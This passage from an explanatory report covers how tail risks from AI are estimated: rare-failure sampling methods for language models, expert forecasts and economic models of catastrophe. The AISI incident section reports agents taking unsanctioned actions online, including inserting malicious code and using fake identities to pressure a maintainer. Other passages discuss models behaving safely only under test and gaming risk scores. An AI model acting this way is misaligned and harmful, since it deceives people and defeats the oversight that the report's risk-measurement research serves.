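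The Delphi study comes closer to what Sharpe wants because it asked for forecasts with and without additional efforts to reduce the risks. The average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% with such efforts. But Saeri and colleagues described the efforts only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A government therefore can't use the drop to estimate how much any particular law would achieve.

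Ezra Karger, who led the survey on AI and growth, defends collecting these forecasts even though nobody can yet check them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them with surveys of expected inflation and growth, which economists have repeated since the 1960s. Asking the same questions regularly would show how beliefs respond to new systems and incidents. If the estimated risk rose suddenly after a serious incident, a government could infer that informed people had learned something important, even if it had little confidence in the level of the estimate.

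## Estimating rare failures of AI systems from tests

Developers can collect data on an AI system's rare failures before the public uses it by running the system as often as they can afford, whereas data on wars, epidemics and AI disasters accumulate only as these events happen. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

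### From ten thousand tests to a billion uses

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may answer the same query safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. The table assumes that every use has the same chance of failure, independent of other uses.

| Failure rate per use | Chance of a failure in 10,000 tests | Chance of a failure in a billion uses | Expected failures in a billion uses |
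|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | practically certain | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | practically certain | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 63% | 1 |

If a system fails once in 10 million uses, 10,000 tests would almost certainly show no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 100. Under the bound given earlier for event-free records, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300. A rate just below that would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

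Some queries are also riskier than others. Let Q be the probability that a given query produces a failure, and let F(τ) be the share of queries for which Q is at or below a level τ. If n queries arrive independently from the same distribution, the chance that all of them are at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, therefore give the chance that the worst of them exceeds τ as

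P(max Q > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one query in a million has more than a 10% chance of producing a failure, so that F(0.1) is 0.999999. A test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, while a billion queries would include about a thousand.

The formula requires an accurate value of F far into the tail. If no test query exceeds the 10% level, the raw test data give F(0.1) = 1, so the estimated risk is zero for any number of uses.

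Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
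|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive and still misses anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change:

1. Build an altered version of the model that fails more often.
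2. Draw k answers from the altered version.
3. For each harmful answer, divide the probability that the original model would give it by the probability that the altered model would.
4. Average these ratios over all k answers, counting safe answers as zero.

If p and q are the original and altered models' probabilities for an answer x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is

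(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered one fails half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and 500 answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5% of the failure rate. Sampling from the original model would take 5 million answers to reach the same precision.

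In practice, the altered model doesn't raise the chance of every kind of failure by the same factor. Suppose the failure can happen in two ways, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the altered model produces the first half the time but the second only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost always miss the second kind and give about half the true rate. About once in 2,000 samples, it will include one such answer, which counts as 50 failures and raises the estimate to about 1,000 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every sample gives one that is too low. Long answers make this worse because the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its parts. A 10% difference at each of 100 steps multiplies to a factor of about 14,000.

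Angell and colleagues altered their models by activation steering. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. To keep the altered model close to the original, they also blended the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original partway through an answer. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a useful reduction but far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the ideal example.

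The comparison can't show whether the method works for much rarer failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 answers, and the researchers left out queries for which it never appeared. Errors by the judge also limit how accurately rare failures can be measured. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never fails will appear to fail at that rate.

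Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event, using a score for how close an answer comes to it, so they don't need examples of the event. It also limits how far the copy departs from the original when the ratios become too uneven. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training.

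The researchers could check these results because they chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate independently. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 128 samples gave estimates within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth in 95% of repeated runs, on average across events. An estimate of 1 in 100 million could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 16 in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure expected ten times in a billion uses from one expected 10,000 times. The method's accuracy for harmful behaviour, which is harder to define, remains untested.

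Researchers have also studied rare inputs to models that always give their most likely answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a small model's internal activity. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary sampling. One extrapolation method splits each internal state into two components and recombines components from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give up to 100 million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that recombining them can bias the estimate, because the method makes the components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and components that are uncorrelated on ordinary inputs can still reach extreme values together.

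### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling can estimate Q for a given query, but a developer also needs to know how risky the worst query in a billion will be. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test:

1. Estimate the failure probability p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
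4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line corresponds to the generalised Pareto distribution with γ = 0, whose tail falls exponentially. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1 in a million, the factor is 6/8, or 0.75.

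| Share of queries | Failure probability exceeded |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9% |

A test of 1,000 queries with no failures can therefore predict that some queries will fail regularly in large-scale use. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measured probability were a third as large, the forecast for one query in a billion would fall from 9% to 1.5%.

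Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, "failure" meant giving one particular harmful answer, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. The straight-line method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average and were too low 34% of the time. A lognormal distribution fitted to −ln p using all the test queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This curve was fitted mostly to ordinary cases and, as with records of losses, predicted the tail poorly.

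The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relied on the method's typical accuracy could therefore be badly misled.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues made a similar assumption when they took 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways, and used estimates from 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. Their predictions were accurate, but a random split would put versions of the same request in both parts, so the test gives little evidence about how well the method predicts risk for new kinds of request. Rewording alone can greatly change the risk. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated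 chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest of the 25 versions.

### Training models to fail predictably

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why the straight-line forecast goes wrong. Sampling noise tends to make the forecast too high. If the scores have a fatter tail than the line assumes, the forecast tends to be too low. The forecast can also be much too low when the test contains no example of a rare but dangerous kind of query. In one of the paper's experiments, such queries made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 queries missed them about 87% of the time.

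The forecast was also tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A better forecasting method can't help if common queries contain no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast from its common ones. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large set representing later use, forecast the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

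A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The study's main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a query's risk score.

With this safeguard, forecast training reduced the squared error on passwords unseen in training by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training only to reduce risk reduced the squared error by a factor below 6. The advantage of forecast training was smaller in a game where an agent had to avoid traps. There, forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by 15. Also correcting each forecast using past errors raised these factors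 to 52 and 26, respectively.

These results are encouraging, but the main experiments used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The training also requires risk scores for a set of queries as large as the set being forecast, so it is most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. A model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from a trained model and found no leaks, while the untrained model leaked the password in 388.

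### Estimates without a failing input

Importance sampling has to produce failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that producing them could be dangerous. Extrapolation requires test queries that come measurably close to failure. Neither method works well if a system behaves safely whenever it appears to be under test and causes harm only in rare circumstances that testers can't reproduce.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability from the network's structure. The method starts with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or safe. It then works in three steps:

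1. Treat the system and the detector as one large network, and describe its inputs with a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution in many dimensions.
2. Calculate approximately how each layer of the network transforms that distribution.
3. Read off the probability that the final layer labels the output catastrophic.

Suppose the detector signals a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a signal is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing. But if a single cause activates all 20 on one input in a million, the probability is at least 1 in a million. As with the steps towards catastrophe discussed earlier, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related.

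The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that working layer by layer can lose these relationships. In its example, one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next calculates it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that doesn't retain how the first answer was calculated treats them as independent coin flips and gives a 50% chance of a match. When the proposal appeared, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

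More recent work from the same organisation, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), shows that calculation can beat sampling on basic neural networks with random weights. The method tracks the means and variances of the network's internal values, how those values relate to each other, and how they depart from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a trained language model, whose weights have a structure that random weights lack.

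### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Tests sometimes reveal serious failures without any special method. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described one example in its *Incident Report*. It had run seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

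The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and equally risky, an exact 95% confidence interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. But the risk differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 9 failures in 43 runs, a rate of 21% (interval 10% to 36%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35, a rate of 2.9% (interval 0.07% to 15%). The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI used each model.

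The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. These intervals are therefore too narrow. For example, if the 122 runs were only as informative as 30 independent runs with 3 failures, the interval would be 2% to 27%.

Even a precise rate for these tests would not apply to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The challenge was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Most people don't ask AI to break into a network. We can therefore learn very little from the incident about how often these models will behave this way, although it is strong evidence that they can. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how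 likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

### From a failure rate to social harm

A developer might measure a system's failure rate accurately and still be unable to forecast the harm it will cause, partly because people change how they use it. Suppose ordinary queries fail once in a billion uses and riskier ones fail once in 10,000. If the riskier queries grow from 0.001% of use to 1%, the overall failure rate rises 500-fold although the system hasn't changed. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale. Attackers can also look for queries that testers missed.

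Copies of the same system may fail together. With a failure rate of 1 in a billion, a billion uses produce one failure on average. If failures are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. Suppose instead that every failure comes from a shared flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered during those billion uses and, if triggered, makes 1,000 copies fail at once. The average is still one failure, but the chance of ten or more is 1 in 1,000. Testing copies separately can't distinguish these cases. A thousand simultaneous failures might overwhelm a hospital or power company that could handle them one at a time.

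Failure counts also don't measure severity. Suppose a billion uses produce 100 failures, each costing at least $1,000, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that at least one costs more than $10 million is 1 in a million if the tail index is 2, 0.4% if it is 1.1 and 15% if it is 0.7. More tests would improve the estimate of the number of failures but wouldn't show which index is right, because most tests record only whether an answer was harmful.

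The damage also depends on people and systems outside the test. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The count of unsanctioned actions would have been the same if the maintainer had approved the code and thousands of people had installed it.

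## Expected loss and decisions when the tail is uncertain

Decisions about preventing harm usually start from the expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. When the distribution of losses has a fat tail, most of that sum can come from events larger than any on record. Two analysts who agree about ordinary events can then disagree about the expected loss by a factor of thousands.

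### Expected deaths by tail index

In the table, deaths from events that kill at least 50 people are assumed to follow a Pareto distribution, with every outcome above 8 billion counted as 8 billion.

| Tail index | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Share of the mean from events above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79 | 150 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
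| 0.8 | 119 | 10,700 | 1 in 2,800 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.3 million | 1 in 141 | 99% |

From the first row to the last, the median rises 2.5-fold and the mean more than 8,000-fold. At $10 million per life, preventing one average event would be worth $1.5 billion if the index is 1.5 and about $13 trillion if it is 0.5. The expert panel's forecasts imply an index of 0.23, which would put the mean at about 135 million deaths.

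### The dismal theorem

The cap on deaths keeps these means finite. For economic losses the limit is less obvious, and the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that without one, a standard cost-benefit calculation can break down. He called the result the dismal theorem. His example was climate change, but the argument applies to any threat that could drive consumption towards zero. It has five steps:

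1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y = ln C. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.
2. The amount of consumption worth giving up today for one certain unit in the future is then the average of e^(−ηY), apart from a discount for waiting.
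3. If Y is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, that average is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
4. If s is unknown and the analyst has to learn it from a limited number of observations, the forecast for Y becomes a Student-t distribution, as derived earlier.
5. Under a Student-t distribution, the average of e^(−ηY) is infinite.

The last step is to compare how the probability of a fall in Y and the value of an extra unit change with the size of the fall. Far into the lower tail, the probability declines as a power of the size, while the value grows exponentially. With 10 degrees of freedom, a fall of 11 is about 2.9 times less likely than a fall of 10, but an extra unit is worth 7.4 times as much. Each further step down the tail therefore adds more to the average than the one before. More data raises the power, but the exponential growth in value still eventually outweighs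 the decline in probability. The original distribution need not be normal, because the fat tail comes from uncertainty about s.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor D, below which people die. He ties it to the value of a life, V, measured in years of consumption:

D = (1 + (η − 1)V)^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η = 2 and V = 100, roughly the usual estimate for one person, the floor is 1% of present consumption. He argues that the value of a whole civilisation could be much higher, and a V of 1,000 gives a floor of 0.1%. Under the theorem, the average grows without limit as V does, for any finite amount of data.

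How much the floor matters depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose Y is centred on zero with a scale of 0.2 and η is 2. Under a normal distribution, the average is 1.08 and the floor has no visible effect. Under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, outcomes at or below the floor add 0.9 to the average if the floor is 1% of present consumption, and 27 if it is 0.1%. With 10 degrees of freedom, they add less than 0.00001 with either floor, and the floor would have to be about one fifty-millionth of present consumption for them to add 1.

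The theorem is therefore correct about the limit, but it can be irrelevant in practice with as few as ten good observations of the process. We have no observations of an economy transformed by AI, so the case with few degrees of freedom is more relevant.

### Objections and replies

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) first objects to the assumption that the utility of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the collision, even at odds of 1 in 10²⁰. Societies actually accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinous. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on a life.

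He also shows that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite result. If 1/C has a Pareto tail, the expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as the tail index is larger than η. (A fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which Weitzman's model produces, is far more severe.)

To estimate the index, Nordhaus used ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The index was 4.2 for all falls above about 15%, but only 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for the largest. He concludes that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply, since an estimate of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4. The correct requirement is only 3, because his formula uses the power of the density near zero, which is one less than the tail index, while his estimates describe exceedance probabilities. For the largest falls, the 95% range for the index is about 0.9 to 3.8, which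 includes 2, the usual value for risk aversion. The true range is wider because the ten-year periods overlap, as he acknowledges.

Another objection is that scientific evidence may set an upper limit on the uncertain quantity. Nordhaus argues from ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a firm limit keeps the expected loss from being infinite. Weitzman answers that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage, since nobody knows what such warming would do to welfare. The same reply would apply to AI, where a limit on computing power might cap what a system can do without capping the harm it does to people.

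The replies are strongest on arbitrary cut-offs. An analyst can always remove the infinity by bounding utility or truncating the distribution, but Weitzman points out that the answer then depends on the bound. In the worked example, moving the floor from 1% to 0.1% raised its contribution thirtyfold. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Weitzman adds that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own models. He argues that if the function behaves unreasonably at low consumption, results based on it are also fragile. As another example, he reports that the recommended emission cuts are much stricter, even with no uncertainty, when climate damage is subtracted from utility instead of entering as a factor that multiplies consumption.

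Nordhaus has a better argument about policy, which is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't compare actions. If the worst asteroids can't be deflected, they add to expected loss but should have no effect on the budget for deflecting smaller ones. And if two policies both leave an infinite expected loss, we can't use expected loss to rank them. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail, but we can't use it to decide how much to spend. Nordhaus still accepts that tail events deserve careful attention, and he includes "robotic enslavement" in his list of candidates.

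### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. He avoids infinite losses by giving death a utility of zero and life a finite value.

In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth six times yearly consumption in the United States today, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should use the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if the risk is 1%.

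The answer depends heavily on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the multiple rises from 6 to 10 only once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as made up for illustration.

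His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

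With a risk aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to the benefit of 10% growth. Longer lives add far more because they offset the risk of death directly. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only increases consumption, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves mortality.

These models leave out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety and the possibility of growth without advanced AI. It finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

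### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

In a companion paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks what society should pay to make it safer. The paper starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

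The model needs assumptions about how well spending works. If x is spending per person and N the population, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−aNx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that money could remove, and a the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. People alive today are the only ones who count. Including one future generation of the same size raises the budget to 29.5%.

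Halving the initial risk lowers the best budget to 8.3% of GDP, and at an initial risk of 0.1% the best budget is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, drawing the risk uniformly between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in about two-thirds.

That average is not the best budget for a government that has to choose before it knows the risk, because each run takes its inputs as known. In the model, the expected benefit of spending is proportional to δ₀, so if δ₀ were the only unknown, the best budget would be the one for its mean of 1%, or 15.8% of GDP.

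Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future people. This conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how well the spending would prevent it, and for AI neither estimate comes from data.

#### A probability or a tail

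Both of Jones's papers model catastrophe using a probability of extinction. In these models either everyone dies or nobody does, with no disasters of intermediate size. A tail index matters only if the analyst adds those disasters or uses a fitted tail to estimate the extinction probability.

Adding them can change the result substantially. When deaths follow a capped Pareto with an index α well below 1, outcomes in which everyone dies make up a share of expected deaths close to

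1 − α.

With a tail index of 0.5, extinction accounts for half of expected deaths, so counting smaller disasters doubles expected deaths for the same extinction probability. With an index of 0.8, extinction accounts for only about a fifth, and counting smaller disasters multiplies expected deaths by about five. If the same spending also reduced the smaller disasters, Jones's budgets would be too low. A higher index means a thinner tail, which puts more of the expected harm in events that a government might survive and learn from.

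### Four rules for one decision

An analyst may have to give advice while the shape of the tail is still disputed. Suppose a company expects one serious AI incident a year, and the loss from each follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10 million and a cap of $100 billion. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would limit each loss to $1 billion. Three tail indices are plausible, and the last column weights them 50%, 40% and 10%.

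| Yearly figure | Index 2 | Index 1.1 | Index 0.7 | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $20 million | $70 million | $505 million | $89 million |
| Expected loss with it | $20 million | $47 million | $109 million | $40 million |
| Average of the worst 1% without it | $200 million | $3.3 billion | $36 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Average of the worst 1% with it | $190 million | $930 million | $1 billion | $920 million |
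| Chance of a loss above $1 billion without it | 0.01% | 0.6% | 4% | 0.7% |

Minimising expected loss favours the safeguard, which costs $30 million and saves $49 million a year under the mixture. But about $40 million of that saving comes from the index with a weight of 10%. If that weight falls to 5% and the other five percentage points move to the index of 2, the saving drops to $29 million and the safeguard no longer minimises expected loss. The method uses all the available information, but its result can depend on a weight that nobody can justify to within five percentage points.

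Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, here the worst 1%. Taleb and colleagues note that insurers hedge using expected shortfall rather than exceedance probabilities. If the company has $1 billion in reserves and wants them to cover the average loss in its worst 1% of years, it needs the safeguard unless it is confident that the tail index is 2. This rule suits an organisation whose main concern is staying solvent. It still requires an assumption about the tail, and without a cap on losses, expected shortfall is infinite whenever the index is 1 or less.

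A company that doesn't trust any weights on the plausible distributions can compare the worst expected cost across them. That cost is $505 million without the safeguard and $139 million with it, including the price of the safeguard, so the company should buy it. This decision depends on which distributions are in the set. If the company excludes the distribution with an index of 0.7, the worst expected cost is $70 million without the safeguard and $77 million with it, so the company should not buy it. An analyst can always add a fatter tail, so each distribution in the set needs some support from data or a known mechanism.

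Taleb and colleagues defend a stricter form of this caution for threats that multiply and could endanger everyone. They want evidence that something is harmless before people accept it. They cite Dutch dykes, which engineers build for extreme sea levels, including some beyond any on record. Dykes are a helpful but easy example, because builders know what the water will do and roughly what protection costs. Delaying AI may also lead to more deaths if the technology would have improved medicine, as in Jones's model with lower mortality.

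The last rule sets a fixed limit on the chance of a bad outcome. If the company tolerates a loss above $1 billion no more than once in 1,000 years, it needs the safeguard under two of the three indices and under the mixture. Such a limit is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't account for the safeguard's price or the size of losses above $1 billion. A small failure rate can also breach the limit. If the safeguard failed one time in 20, the yearly chance of such a loss under an index of 0.7 would be 0.2%, twice the limit, although the safeguard would still deliver 95% of its expected saving.

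Fixed limits work best when the estimated risk is far from the limit. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release on the Delphi study discussed earlier, one of the study's authors says people would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is loose because the release gives no numerical limit for those industries and the study counts purely financial losses as catastrophes. But if the tolerable chance were 1 in 10,000, the true risk would have to be 1,000 times lower than the experts' figure to meet it, so the shape of the tail would hardly affect the decision.

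### The upper tail of growth

Thin-tailed forecasts can also understate good or disruptive outcomes. If a government collects 30% of output as tax, and output starts at 100 and grows 2.5% a year for 25 years, revenue rises from 30 to 56. Allowing for a normally distributed error in that persistent growth rate, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, raises expected revenue to 59. Adding a 1% chance that growth is 30% a year throughout raises expected revenue to roughly 270, while median revenue stays at about 56.

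A finance ministry that budgeted on the second mean would run short of money in almost every case, but if it used only the thin-tailed forecast it would have no plan for the boom. The median and a low percentile are better guides for spending commitments, with the chance of a boom handled in a separate plan. The mean also depends on how long the boom lasts. If growth falls from 30% back to 2.5% after ten years, expected revenue is 64. These figures all assume that tax stays at 30% of output, which might not hold if income moved from wages to profits.

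The value of a boom also depends on whether it is measured in money or welfare. The 1% chance of the 25-year boom raises expected output by a factor of about 4.6. Under Jones's utility function with risk aversion of 2, however, that chance is worth about as much to people as a certain 1% increase in consumption. With logarithmic utility, it is worth about as much as a certain 6% increase. An enormous upper tail in growth is therefore a weak argument for taking risks with AI, unless utility keeps rising steadily with wealth or the growth also lengthens lives.

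The upper tail matters more for the value of preparing. Suppose AI progress has been rapid and a government considers new tax rules and help for displaced workers for 2045–2049. The preparation costs 0.1% of output a year and saves 5% a year if growth averages more than 10%, so it pays for itself if the chance of such growth is above 2%. The normal curve through the economists' outer percentiles gave 0.5%, the Student-t gave 2.3%, and the survey's pooled distribution gave 5%. The preparation is therefore worthwhile under the last two forecasts but not the first, although all three came from the same survey answers.

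### Reporting an estimate that depends on a tail

Readers can judge such a result only if the analyst reports the choices behind it. A minimum report contains five items, shown here for the earlier example of 1,000 recorded losses:

- The quantity and its limits: the dollar loss from a single incident, with no cap.
- The distribution: a Pareto tail with an index of 1.1.
- The threshold at which the tail starts: $10 million.
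- The number of tail observations: 50, which gives the index a standard error of about 0.16.
- The answer, with at least two other shapes: the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.0025% under the Pareto, 0.00007% under a lognormal, and about 1 in 9 billion under a truncated power law.

The standard error alone would give a range of about 0.0003% to 0.02% for the Pareto estimate. The lognormal and truncated power law estimates both fall below that range, so a confidence interval around the Pareto estimate can't substitute for testing other distributions.

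A report of an expected loss should also give the cap and the share of the total that comes from events larger than any on record. If that share is 90%, the estimate is mostly extrapolation, however many small events the analyst counted. For a decision, the most useful addition is the break-even probability, such as the 2% in the example of preparing for rapid growth. It lets people who disagree about the tail see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

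The same practice applies to forecasts based on judgement. A report that estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction should state, next to the probability, that there are no tail observations. It should name the source of the probability, such as a survey median or a product of estimated probabilities for each step, instead of a threshold and a fitted curve. It should also give the result under at least two other ways of combining the same answers.
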